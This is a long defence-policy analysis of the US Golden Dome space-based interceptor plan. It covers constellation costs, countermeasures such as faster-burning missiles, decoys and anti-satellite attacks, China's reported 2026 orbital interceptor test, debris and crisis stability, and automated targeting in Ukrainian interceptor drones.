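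Small satellites make more sense in the midcourse phase, when Booz Allen expects to have about 15 minutes to intercept a missile. In that time, even the 240 kg satellite's interceptor, which gains only 1.45 km/s, could travel some 1,300 km, and the absentee ratio would fall to about 100. But the interceptor would then have to distinguish the warhead from decoys, a problem that boost-phase defence is meant to avoid. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed in a 2012 study that boost-phase defence "tends to be renamed ascent-phase defense when the kinematic realities set in".

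### Faster missiles, more missiles and dummies

The most important number in the calculation is how long the missile's engines burn, which the attacker controls. Besides Garwin's 100-second missile from the 1990 debate, Lair and colleagues cite a report to an early panel on Reagan's programme, which found that a solid-fuelled ICBM could burn out in 60 seconds with the loss of less than 20% of its payload. The constellation needs 30,700 satellites to defend against four such missiles, more than five times as many as for the 100-second missile. The defender has to pay for the extra satellites again every five years, even though the attacker only has to change the missile's design once.

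Replacing existing missiles takes many years, but Russia and China have already begun to shorten the time available to intercept their missiles in other ways. Russia designed the Topol-M to burn much faster than the older Topol. In 2017 it also tested giving each warhead its own small motor, so that the warheads can separate as soon as the main engines stop. This removes the extra 100 seconds that make the Sarmat look easy to stop. Some analysts think China's new DF-61 works the same way.

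Attackers can also launch more missiles at once. Against the Hwasong-18, each additional missile fired from the same area requires about 350 more satellites. At the institute's low price, these cost $1.5 billion, or 76 times the $20 million that the American Physical Society gives as the cost of an additional ICBM. In the budget office's design, an eleventh missile would require 780 more satellites, which would cost $17 billion, about 860 times the cost of the missile. These ratios cover only the satellites' first five years. They are also far worse for the defender than those in the fight against Shaheds, where a defender with interceptor drones usually spends less than the attacker.

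The extra missiles could be cheap rockets with crude guidance and no payload, because the defender would have to commit its interceptors before it could tell them from real ICBMs. Lair and colleagues suggest that China could exploit this even in peacetime, by regularly launching research rockets whose exhaust looks like that of an ICBM's first stage. A system set to fire within seconds might waste interceptors on these rockets. The defender could avoid this by waiting longer before firing, but would then need more satellites.

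An attacker could also stagger its launches, first firing missiles from silos to draw off the interceptors overhead, then launching mobile missiles from further along the satellites' path, where the constellation would now be thinner. Lair and colleagues think that careful design, with satellites on several different tracks, could counter this tactic. Attackers could also fly their missiles on lower paths, which keep them longer in the atmosphere, where orbital interceptors have difficulty reaching them. Lower paths shorten a missile's range, so this tactic best suits missiles fired from submarines.

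### The case for building a constellation

Supporters expect cheaper launches to make space-based interceptors less expensive, and cost estimates have already fallen somewhat as a result. Older studies, which assumed launch prices of about $10,000 a pound, estimated that a constellation would cost from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, according to Defense News (2025). When the Congressional Budget Office revised these studies in 2025 to account for cheaper launches, the highest estimate fell to $542 billion.

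How much more could be saved through cheaper launches depends on the price of the hardware. The institute uses SpaceX's current price of $4,200 a kilogram, while the budget office assumes $500, which it expects from new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship. At $500, the institute's North Korean constellation would cost $9.4 billion instead of $24.3 billion. Using 6 km/s interceptors would lower that to $5.6 billion, because their extra fuel would cost little to launch. Cheaper launches would save little on a constellation of $22 million satellites. Launches make up less than 5% of the budget office's $743 billion total, so even free launches would save under $40 billion.

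Supporters therefore need the satellites to become cheap. Companies already mass-produce internet satellites, but Aerospace America notes that it is less clear how far this experience applies to interceptors. Unlike an internet satellite, an interceptor needs thrusters that can accelerate it at 15 g and a seeker that can find a rocket's body inside the rocket's exhaust. Some people in the industry would accept a less reliable interceptor and fire two at each missile. Wright replies that this breaks even only if the simpler version weighs and costs half as much, which he considers unlikely.

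The early firing that Priedhorsky and Wells simulated would reduce the number of satellites needed, even if the satellites became no cheaper. By the institute's figures, firing at 15 seconds instead of 30 would cut the constellation by 32% against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, but by only 16% against China's silo missiles, which burn for longer. Priedhorsky and Wells both served on the American Physical Society panel whose 2025 report was sceptical of boost-phase defence.

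Wright argues against firing very early. A missile travels less than 10 km between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, so the defender learns little about its type or destination in that time. An interceptor fired on a poor guess needs extra fuel to correct its course, which makes the satellite heavier, and its target may turn out to be a harmless rocket. Priedhorsky and Wells avoid the fuel problem with motors that can throttle over a wide range. Their result therefore depends on new hardware as well as faster detection, because ordinary solid rockets cannot throttle this way.

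The best argument for a constellation is that it could be worth having even if it couldn't stop a Russian or Chinese attack. A study from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends orbital interceptors partly because North Korea and Iran are improving their missiles faster than the present defences can comfortably handle. Destroying missiles during boost would also leave fewer warheads and decoys for the interceptors in Alaska and California. The Pentagon seems to be moving towards more limited aims. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* reports that the first phase is meant to deter a small attack by a rogue state and a strike aimed at killing American leaders.

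To be able to take two shots at each of four Hwasong-18s, the United States would need about 2,830 satellites, which would cost $249 billion over 20 years at the budget office's price. If each warhead would otherwise do a hypothetical $1 trillion of damage, the four would do $4 trillion. Buying the constellation could then be reasonable, since it would be worth its price if there were more than about a 6% chance, over 20 years, that North Korea fired the missiles and only the constellation could stop them.

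North Korea would not stay at four missiles. If it fired eight Hwasong-18s at once, the defender would have one shot at each instead of two, and if it fired more, some would face no interceptor at all. The War Zone points out that far cheaper ground-based systems might deal with such small attacks, although not during the boost phase. The case for space-based interceptors thus depends on how badly decoys would fool the ground-based ones, since a constellation has no other clear advantage against a handful of missiles. A constellation may offer less against a strike on American leaders, because an attacker would probably use submarines close to the coast and low flight paths.

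### Contracts, money and Congress

The Space Force has split its $3.2 billion for orbital interceptors into 20 contracts and expects to start integrating the weapons into Golden Dome in 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Anduril have announced work on prototypes. Another company, Voyager, had begun buying makers of suitable rocket systems before Trump announced the programme, Scientific American reports. A successful demonstration in 2028 would show that an interceptor can work in orbit, but it would provide little evidence about whether a factory can make 1,600 a year at a tolerable price.

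Guetlein shares that doubt. He told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the Pentagon has other options if boost-phase interceptors prove unaffordable, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome’s 12-figure spending* (2026). One is a midcourse interceptor, for which the Space Force requested prototype proposals from companies in November 2025. Midcourse interception would need fewer satellites but would face the decoy problem again.

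The planned budgets are too small for a constellation like the budget office's. Congress had provided about $23 billion for Golden Dome by May 2026, and the Pentagon asked for another $17.5 billion for 2027. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, projects that annual funding will rise from $14.7 billion in 2028 to $16 billion in 2031. Even if the Pentagon spent the combined total of roughly $100 billion on satellites at $22 million each, it could buy only about 4,600, well short of one full set.

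The money for 2027 is not secure either. Only $398 million of the request is in the ordinary defence budget (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). The other $17.1 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority. In August Guetlein warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress makes the funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The same month he said the programme had already committed 90% of its money (Aerospace America, 2026, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*).

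In November the government was running on a stopgap budget. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said that work was continuing with money committed from the 2026 reconciliation bill, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). That money can keep development going for a while, but mass production would need much larger sums every year.

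Opposition in Congress comes mainly from Democrats. Senator Jeff Merkley, who requested the budget office's estimate, called the project "a massive giveaway to defense contractors". Representative Seth Moulton said at Guetlein's hearing that a limited defence would be more feasible than the impenetrable shield Trump had promised. The Pentagon has moved some way towards that view. Trump said in 2025 that Golden Dome would stop "very close to 100 percent" of missiles, but the department says in its latest budget request that the goal is not a perfect defence.

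A constellation whose satellites last five years needs support from several presidents in a row, which may be harder to obtain than the first set of satellites. A former Pentagon official quoted in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) fears that the cost, the partisan disputes and the close association with Trump could end the programme when he leaves office. If a later government stopped buying replacements, about a fifth of the interceptors would be gone after a year and nearly all after five.

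## China's 2026 orbital interceptor test and the threat to satellites

China reportedly tested an orbital interceptor in late October 2026, while Congress was arguing over funding for American ones. Three people familiar with the test told Reuters that a Chinese satellite named Shiyan-33 launched a projectile at a missile on its way up from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Reuters called it the first publicly known demonstration of such a weapon. This type of interceptor could also destroy satellites, including any interceptors that the United States puts in orbit.

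### The shot in late October

On 1 December Reuters cited four anonymous people who described a weapons test a few hundred kilometres up. One of them said the weapon could hit another satellite with a missile or projectile, according to The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). Three days later Reuters' sources named the satellite and said its target had been a missile, a claim that comes only from three unnamed people. A Pentagon official confirmed that China had tested a space weapon but did not describe it, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of a test.

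Vantor, an American company that watches satellites, photographed Shiyan-33 from about 50 km away on 23 August and again on 10 November, as Trevithick reported in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (2026). The pictures show steerable thrusters and a ring that could hold a payload, but no obvious launcher, and no payload on the ring in August. The satellite measures 10 metres across, including a 3.5-metre solar panel on each side, which leaves about 3 metres for the body.

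LeoLabs, which tracks satellites by radar, found that Shiyan-33 had made a series of small altitude changes around the time of the test. But it told Axios that it had seen only "minor indications" of unusual behaviour, on 2 September and 27 October, and too little evidence for a clear link to a weapons test (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Such faint signs would be expected if the satellite pushed the interceptor out gently and the interceptor's motor lit at a distance, because the push would barely change the satellite's orbit.

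The exact date is also uncertain. Independent observers noticed that Shiyan-33's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan, in northern China, on 31 October. Nobody has confirmed that this missile was the target.

Reuters could not find out whether the projectile hit its target. One of the two sources in ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) thought an explosive strike unlikely because nobody had seen new fragments in low orbit. That inference is reasonable if the target was a satellite but weaker if it was a missile, because most of a missile's wreckage would fall back to Earth within minutes, and any pieces of the interceptor that stayed in orbit might be few and short-lived. China's ground-launched tests against suborbital targets in 2010 and 2013 left no long-lived debris, according to The Space Review.

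Even a hit would be weak evidence that China could defend itself this way in a war. China launched the missile itself, so the engineers knew when and where it would rise and could position the satellite beforehand. It is also unclear whether this was an attempt at boost-phase interception, with the missile's engines still burning, or whether the missile was coasting, which makes it an easier target. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that studies space security, told Reuters that China would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to cover the whole planet, for the same reasons as the United States.

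### Why a missile interceptor can hit a satellite

A satellite is an easier target than a missile. The satellite's engines are off, so anyone with a good radar can predict its orbit days ahead, while a rising missile accelerates and may swerve.

The time available matters even more. To stop a missile, an interceptor has to be near the launch site during a specific three-minute window, so the budget office's design needs 390 satellites for each one within reach. An attacker trying to destroy a satellite can wait hours or days for the interceptor and target to pass close to each other, so even a single orbital interceptor, almost useless for missile defence, can destroy a satellite.

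Nor does it need much speed of its own. Two satellites 400 km up whose orbits cross at an angle of 30° meet at

2 × 7.67 km/s × sin 15° = 4 km/s,

so an interceptor only has to steer into the other's path. High orbits are not entirely safe either. Climbing from 400 km to the height of the geostationary satellites, 36,000 km up, takes a boost of about 2.4 km/s and a little over five hours. An interceptor built for 4 km/s has enough speed for that, though it would need batteries and sensors for a much longer flight.

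China's ground-launched SC-19 destroyed a satellite in 2007, and China described the 2010 and 2013 tests of the same system as missile defence. The United States shot down its own failing satellite USA 193 in 2008 with an SM-3, a ship-launched missile interceptor. Two of Reuters' sources said American officials see the Shiyan-33 weapon as a threat to their satellites, and one described it as a "system of many targets". China will likewise count Golden Dome's interceptors as anti-satellite weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon describes them.

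### Missiles from the ground

Thirteen countries are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). Ground-launched missiles have the clearest test record. China flew its SC-19 missile without a known target in 2005 and past a satellite in 2006. In January 2007 it hit the old weather satellite Fengyun-1C at a height of 865 km, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). India destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, and Russia's Nudol missile hit the defunct satellite Cosmos 1408 in November 2021.

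Space-based interceptors would orbit at 300 to 500 km, well below the altitude at which China destroyed a satellite in 2007. Each anti-satellite missile can destroy one satellite. In past tests, each country hit one of its own satellites, which did not manoeuvre to avoid the missile, so the tests show that the method works but not how often it would work in a war.

### Lasers

A laser on the ground can dazzle a satellite's camera temporarily or, with enough power, damage it permanently. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believes China already has several such lasers and may put directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, in orbit by the late 2020s. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports and disputes these claims. Military commentator Song Zhongping told the newspaper that the United States has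 weapons in orbit itself and was behaving like a thief who shouts "stop thief".

One laser can attack only one satellite at a time but can switch quickly between targets. If 7,800 satellites were spread evenly around the Earth at 400 km, about 230 would be above the horizon at any site. Of those, 37 would be more than 20° above it, where the beam passes through less air. Cloud blocks the beam. An interceptor may keep its seeker covered until it fires, so the better targets are probably the separate satellites that detect and track missiles, because their sensors have to stay uncovered.

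### Jamming and cyberattack

Jamming and hacking are the only methods on this list that armies use routinely. According to the Secure World Foundation, all weapons used against satellites in wars so far have been non-destructive. From February 2022 to March 2025, hackers on both sides of the war in Ukraine launched 161 cyber operations against 72 organisations in the space sector, according to *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026). In January 2026, Iran briefly cut its population off from Starlink by sending false signals to ground terminals.

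Most jamming affects receivers in one area and leaves the satellites unharmed. It can still prevent a constellation from firing if the interceptors must wait for a human order, because they need a working link to the commander. Links between satellites are harder to jam from the ground than links to ground stations, and the Pentagon has not said how it would send the order.

Thousands of identical interceptors would run the same software, so a cyberattack that exploited one flaw might disable all of them or, worse, make them fire. Hackers are not publicly known to have taken over a military constellation, and armed forces protect such systems much better than the companies and agencies that make up most of the 72 targets protect theirs. The risk is therefore hard to estimate, but a cyberattack is the only cheap attack that would not get more expensive as the constellation grew.

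### Weapons already in orbit

A satellite can ram another, shoot at it, grab it with an arm, jam it at close range or spray its optics. The Soviet Union put a 23 mm cannon in orbit in the 1970s, and in 2022 a Chinese satellite towed another to a different orbit, according to *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The American military disclosed in September 2026 that it too has weapons in orbit, but did not say what they are.

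Russia has been the most active. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, it has launched probable prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons into low orbit in five different years since 2017 and placed the four most recent in orbits matching those of American national security satellites. In July 2020 Cosmos 2543 released an object at 140 to 186 metres per second, according to The Space Review. That is too fast for an ordinary inspection satellite. In 2026 several Cosmos satellites moved close to X36, a radar satellite of the Finnish company ICEYE, which supplies images to Ukraine. According to *Checkmate?*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, interference with the satellite's data is more likely than a physical attack.

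Each of these weapons threatens one satellite, or a few if it carries several projectiles. Unlike a ground-launched missile, it can follow its target for months and strike almost without warning. But trackers can see it following the target, and they would notice twenty Russian satellites shadowing twenty American interceptors.

### A nuclear explosion in orbit

Only a nuclear weapon could destroy much of a constellation at once. Its X-rays would immediately damage satellites in direct view. A burst at 400 km would have about 900 of 7,800 satellites at that height in view, though how many failed would depend on the size of the bomb and the satellites' shielding. The Earth's magnetic field would also trap electrons from the explosion, which would wear out other satellites' electronics over weeks or months. The American Starfish Prime test, at about the same height, disabled several satellites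 this way in 1962.

American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and had already put an unarmed test satellite in orbit. Analysts identify the satellite as Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 and describes as a research satellite. The US Defense Intelligence Agency says a nuclear weapon in orbit could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (quoted in David, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, 2026).

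In November 2026 German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch an armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that Russia's embassy in Germany called the claim propaganda. The German government said it took the reports seriously but did not confirm them, and there has been no sign of a launch.

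Russia and China would also lose their own satellites if low orbit became unusable. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes how Russian military thinkers nevertheless consider making it unusable in a nuclear war. The idea has some logic, since the United States depends on low orbit more than Russia does.

| Method | Tests or use so far | Satellites one attack could affect |
|---|---|---|
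| Ground-launched missile | four countries have destroyed their own satellites | one |
| Ground-based laser | several in China, according to the DIA | one at a time, with about 37 well placed |
| Jamming | routine in current wars | all that depend on the jammed link |
| Cyberattack | 161 operations in the war in Ukraine | possibly all that share the software |
| Orbital weapon | Russian prototypes since 2017, China in 2026 | one or a few |
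| Nuclear explosion | Starfish Prime, 1962 | up to 900 at once, more over the following weeks |

### Twenty satellites out of 7,800

An attacker can get missiles past an orbital defence by disabling only the satellites within reach of the launch site. In the budget office's design, that is about 20 of the 7,800 satellites at any moment, each able to cover a circle with a radius of about 645 km. If ten missiles take off together, only those 20 interceptors can reach them in time. If the attacker disables those 20, about 0.3% of the constellation, just before launch, no interceptor can reach the missiles in time.

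Orbital motion then closes the gap. A satellite 400 km up moves over the ground at about 7.2 km/s, so it crosses the full width of the circle in

1,290 km ÷ 7.2 km/s = 179 seconds.

Most satellites cross nearer the edge of the circle, and the average crossing takes 140 seconds. With 20 in the circle at a time, a new one enters every seven seconds. The table shows how many interceptors could reach missiles launched after the attacker has disabled the first 20.

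| Missile launch | Interceptors within reach |
|---|---|
| immediately | 0 |
| 1 minute later | 8 |
| 2 minutes later | 16 |
| 3 minutes later | 20 |

Timing is therefore the attacker's main difficulty. A ground-launched weapon needs several minutes to climb to 400 km, so the attacker must fire it before the target is overhead, then launch all ten missiles within seconds of the impacts. The attacker would have to disable about 63 satellites if the launches took five minutes, and about 280 if they took half an hour. Partial success also helps, because disabling 11 of the 20 leaves nine interceptors for ten missiles, so at least one missile faces no interceptor.

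The price of modern anti-satellite missiles is secret. At an assumed $100 million each, with two fired at every satellite, opening the gap would cost $4 billion. The first set of 7,800 satellites would cost $172 billion, or 43 times as much. Roger Speed estimated a similar ratio for Brilliant Pebbles, 40 to 1, although he assumed much cheaper weapons and a larger share of the constellation within reach.

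Russia and China could launch more than 20 missiles at once, which is simpler than attacking satellites to open a gap in the constellation. A gap would be more useful to a country with few missiles, such as North Korea. But North Korea has not tested an anti-satellite missile, and if it tried to explode a nuclear warhead in orbit, the constellation might be able to shoot down the rocket carrying it. Anti-satellite weapons are therefore a weaker objection to a defence against North Korea than to one against Russia or China.

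### Spares, manoeuvre and self-defence

The losses would be easy to replace, because the budget office's constellation needs nearly 1,600 new satellites a year anyway, or about four a day. Twenty lost satellites amount to less than five days of normal replacement. This makes a large constellation very hard to wear down in a long conflict, but replacement is too slow to fill a gap that lasts three minutes. Spares already in orbit would help, but they must be as spread out as the rest. Keeping 40 interceptors within reach instead of 20 therefore takes another 7,800 satellites, which an attacker could offset with 20 more successful shots.

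Satellites cannot move into a gap fast enough. To shift 645 km along its orbit, a satellite must change its speed by about 39 metres per second and then wait one full orbit, or 93 minutes. The defender could therefore rearrange the constellation in time if the attack came two hours or more in advance, which rules out attacking that early. Dodging is also unlikely to work, because a sideways push of 10 metres per second moves a satellite only 2 km in 200 seconds, and a weapon with its own seeker can follow.

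Shooting back is a particular problem for interceptors, because one that fires at an approaching weapon is used up and can no longer stop an ICBM, just as if the weapon had hit it. Twenty cheap rockets that only looked like anti-satellite weapons could therefore use up all the interceptors above a launch site, unless the defender held fire and accepted the risk that the rockets were real weapons.

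Separate bodyguard satellites would avoid this. According to Samson and Brett, France, Germany, India and Japan are interested in building them, but to protect a few valuable satellites. Giving each of 7,800 interceptors its own bodyguard would roughly double the size of the constellation. There may be better protection that the public doesn't know about. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, who heads the Space Force's Combat Forces Command, said in February 2026 that he would not describe his protective measures because he wanted them to work.

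### What interceptor drones would lose

Interceptor drone crews use satellites, and how much they would lose in an attack on satellites depends on which orbit it reached. Starlink and many surveillance satellites fly in low orbit, while navigation and early-warning satellites fly much higher, as Cook explains in *How China’s space weapons could threaten America* (2026). A nuclear explosion or debris cloud in low orbit would therefore disrupt communications first.

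Communications are also what crews would miss most. In February 2026, for example, some Ukrainian units could not intercept anything after losing Starlink. Crews can fall back on mobile networks, cables and radio, but reports from distant radars may then arrive later. Suppose the change adds one minute to the two that a crew needs to launch. With 30 km of radar warning, the crew could still guard a strip 50 km wide against propeller-driven Shaheds. Against jet drones at 500 km/h, the attack drone would cover 25 km before launch and leave only 5 km for the pursuit:

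5 km × 300 ÷ 500 = 3 km on each side.

The strip would shrink from 16 km to 6 km. Pilots who now fly interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away would also have to return to the field.

Losing satellite navigation would matter less. Jamming of GPS and similar systems is already rampant, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). An interceptor drone can fly without satellite navigation because radar directs the pilot to the target and a camera guides the rest of the flight. The loss may hurt the attacker more, because a Shahed has to find a fixed point hundreds of kilometres away without a pilot, and its backup system, which estimates its position from its own movements, drifts over that distance.

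Early-warning satellites detect the hot exhaust of rockets, so they do little to help find propeller-driven drones. If these satellites failed, people in Ukrainian cities and Patriot crews would have less warning of ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop. Ukraine would also find it harder to locate launch sites in Russia without radar images from companies such as ICEYE, though RUSI notes that allied governments could partly make up for the loss.

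Without satellites, a drone defence would be slower and its coverage patchier, with the least effect in cities that have their own radars and cables. There is no public estimate of how many interceptions Ukraine would lose. Jamming the pilots' radio links is probably the more pressing danger, because it doesn't require attacking satellites.

### Debris

China's 2007 test left 3,536 trackable pieces, most of them high enough to stay up for decades. Russia's test left more than 1,500 within hours, and the count later passed 1,800. U.S. Space Command also expected hundreds of thousands of smaller pieces (*Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*, 2021). Trackers have catalogued 6,904 pieces from all such tests, and 2,773 of them, or 40%, were still in orbit in early 2026.

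Destroying 20 interceptors to open a gap would create 36,000 fragments if each broke into as many pieces as Cosmos 1408. That is over five times as many as all the tests produced, though the true number might be lower because interceptors would probably weigh less than Cosmos 1408. At 300 to 500 km, drag from the thin air would clear most of the fragments within a few years, much sooner than at the height of the 2007 test, but collisions throw some pieces into higher orbits. Meanwhile, the surviving interceptors and everyone else's satellites and space stations would have to fly through the debris.

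The prospect of debris may discourage attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that destructive tests gain a country little, and the United States has given up destructive tests with ground-launched missiles. But debris would hardly deter a government about to start a nuclear war. Concern about debris matters more in smaller conflicts, where jamming achieves much of the same effect without creating any.

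### Crisis stability

A crisis is stable if neither side gains by striking first. Critics argue that space weapons make crises less stable. *How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes space as a place where attack is easier than defence, which rewards whoever moves first.

The gap calculation supports this view, since an attack on the interceptors works only if it comes before the missiles. China also has a particular reason for concern, because if the United States struck first and destroyed all but ten of China's ICBMs, a constellation too small to stop a full attack would be large enough to stop the remaining ten. In a crisis, Chinese leaders might therefore feel pressure to launch early or to disable the satellites while they could.

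Supporters see the same constellation as a deterrent. An attacker would have to begin by destroying 20 American satellites, which would make its intentions clear and give the United States a few minutes' notice. About four satellites a day would fail or fall out of orbit anyway, but these would be scattered around the world, so the only plausible explanation for losing 20 at once over one missile field would be an attack. Gagnon argues more broadly for weapons in orbit, saying that "you can't run away from a bully forever" and sometimes have to hit back.

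The supporters' argument is convincing for an attack that leaves wreckage. It is less convincing for jamming, a dazzled sensor or a satellite that comes too close, because none of these shows clearly whether a war has begun. The Secure World Foundation points out that many of Russia's manoeuvres near other satellites could have peaceful purposes. No country has destroyed another's satellite, and RUSI calls that a red line, but there is no such agreement about lesser interference.

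The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, so neither the Shiyan-33 test nor an American interceptor constellation would break it. If China built a constellation at the same height, about 20 American interceptors could reach any one of its satellites within three minutes at any time. A Chinese constellation of the same size would pose the same threat to each American satellite, and both governments would have to decide within those minutes whether to fire before they lost the chance.

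## Autonomous targeting in interceptor drones and in orbit

The crew of an interceptor drone usually has minutes to decide whether to attack a Shahed, while a commander with interceptors in orbit might have only seconds after an ICBM takes off. Ukraine has begun by automating the final stage of an interception, and people still choose the targets. With interceptors in orbit, a person would not have time for the first steps, recognising a missile and deciding to fire.

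### What people and machines do on an interceptor drone

Most Ukrainian pilots still flew interceptors by hand in early 2026. The Zirka, made by the Ukrainian company Noctis, has a small onboard computer with vision software that Noctis trained on data from real interceptions, according to 24 Kanal's *Український дрон навчили самостійно переслідувати реактивні "Шахеди"* (2026). When the software finds an aircraft in the camera image, the operator has to confirm the target. The software then works out the target's position dozens of times a second and corrects the interceptor's course until impact.

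Zoria (2026) reported in November, in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*, that an upgraded Zirka had shot down a Russian jet drone. The crew's main remaining job was to manage the closing speed. According to the manufacturer's website (Zirka, *Shahed interceptor with auto-guidance*), the drone flies twice as fast as a Shahed, or about 370 km/h. Unless the upgrade made it much faster, it had to meet the jet drone roughly head-on. If the target were flying at 500 km/h, the two would close at 242 metres a second. At that rate, software that corrects the course 30 times a second acts every 8 metres, while a pilot who needs a third of a second to see the picture and react acts only after 80 metres.

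Finding the target early matters as much as reacting quickly. Suppose the interceptor is on a path that would miss by 100 metres. The sideways acceleration it needs is

2 × 100 m ÷ (time left)².

If the software detects the jet drone 500 metres away, the interceptor has about two seconds to correct its course and needs almost 5 g of acceleration, probably too much for a small drone. At 2 km, it has eight seconds and needs only 0.3 g. Noctis plans to give the next version, Zirka 2.0, a thermal camera with a range of up to 2 km. That version should also fly itself to the search area and detonate automatically near the target.

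A more automated system passed a combat trial in Kharkiv region by June 2026. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said it automates 95% of an interception, from launch to impact. *ШI-перехоплення* (Богапов, 2026) attributes the system to a company in Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster. The operator watches targets move in real time, chooses one and gives the order to attack. The system then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, recognises it and steers into it, 24 Kanal reported. Ukraine was expanding production of these interceptors, according to RBC-Ukraine.

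The table compares them with an orbital interceptor that has to fire within 15 seconds of a missile's launch.

| Step | Drone flown by hand | Zirka | System tested near Kharkiv | Orbital interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | radar, then pilot by camera | radar, then software by camera | radar, then software | satellites and software |
| Identification | pilot | software, with operator's confirmation | operator, then software | software |
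| Choice of target | crew | operator | operator | software |
| Flight to the target | pilot | pilot | software | software |
| Final approach | pilot | software | software | software |

The American military calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". None of the three drones meets that definition, because a person selects the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, found that no army had yet fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself, though Russia's V2U attack drone came closest. Narrower functions such as target recognition were already routine in Ukraine.

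### Hit rates, workload and jamming

Fedorov's 95% is the share of the work that the machine does, not a hit rate, and the reports of his announcement do not give the number of interceptors that flew in the trial or the number that hit. Wild Hornets attributes the Sting's reported improvement to practice and better ground control systems, so that improvement is not evidence for machine vision either. The case for machine vision therefore rests more on how it works than on measured results.

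In February 2026, Ukraine's interceptors made about 24 kills per 100 sorties. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of the 76 failures were misses in the final approach and the software prevented half of those, kills would rise to about 33 and sorties per kill would fall from 4.2 to 3. The software would then save money as long as it added less than 40% to the price of each drone, or $1,200 to $2,000 at Zelensky's prices. A hobby computer costs far less than that. The saving would be much smaller if most interceptors fail because they never find a target, a problem that better radar would do more to fix.

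The effect on workload could be larger. Fedorov has not said what the 95% figure measures, but if it is the share of time, a five-minute interception needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention, and one operator could start 20 interceptions in the time a pilot now takes to fly one. Somebody still has to load and launch the drones, but even a tenfold gain would help against the large waves of attack drones over the Black Sea. Noctis also hopes that automation will make results depend less on how tired or skilled a pilot is, which would matter to the many Air Force crews that had not shot down anything.

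Jamming affects the two systems differently. A Zirka approaching a Shahed from behind gains about 51 metres a second, so it would take 39 seconds to reach the target from 2 km away. Once the operator has confirmed the target, the Zirka needs no radio link for those 39 seconds. In a five-minute flight, the pilot would still need the link for about the first four minutes and 20 seconds. The Kharkiv system should depend less on the link after the order to attack, although it would probably still need radar updates if the Shahed changed course. Fog and cloud remain a problem for both systems, because the software relies on the camera's images. The infrared spotlights that Russia fitted in order to blind pilots may also blind the software.

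### Masses and swarms

Almost all of Ukraine's interceptor drones still fight in large numbers without coordinating with each other. In a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission, each drone has its own pilot, according to CSIS, and a single small attack drone can occupy three to six people. These people coordinate through a central network. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way.

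Ukraine does not count swarms separately in its published sortie and kill figures, so their exact share cannot be calculated. It must be very small, since most pilots were flying by hand when the government released those figures. In the descriptions of Zirka and the Kharkiv system, too, an operator directs an interceptor at a chosen target, with no mention of interceptors dividing targets among themselves.

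Coordination would bring a real but limited gain. Suppose ten interceptors face ten Shaheds and each has a 60% chance of hitting its target. If every interceptor gets a different Shahed, the average result is six kills. If each picks one at random, several will chase the same Shahed and the average falls to

10 × (1 − 0.94¹⁰) = 4.6 kills.

A central computer could assign targets just as well, without any communication between the drones. A swarm would do better mainly when the central link failed, or when one interceptor missed and another nearby could take over. The swarm would need links between the drones, which Russia could also try to jam. Brilliant Pebbles, which were meant to divide targets among themselves, would have been closer to a true swarm than any system in these figures.

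### Golden Dome's first tests

On 23 June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the "first milestone test" of Golden Dome. In a statement reported by The Debrief, he said a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats". Cueing a weapon means directing it to where it should search for a target. The test used a directed-energy weapon, a type that includes lasers and microwaves, against drones and cruise missiles.

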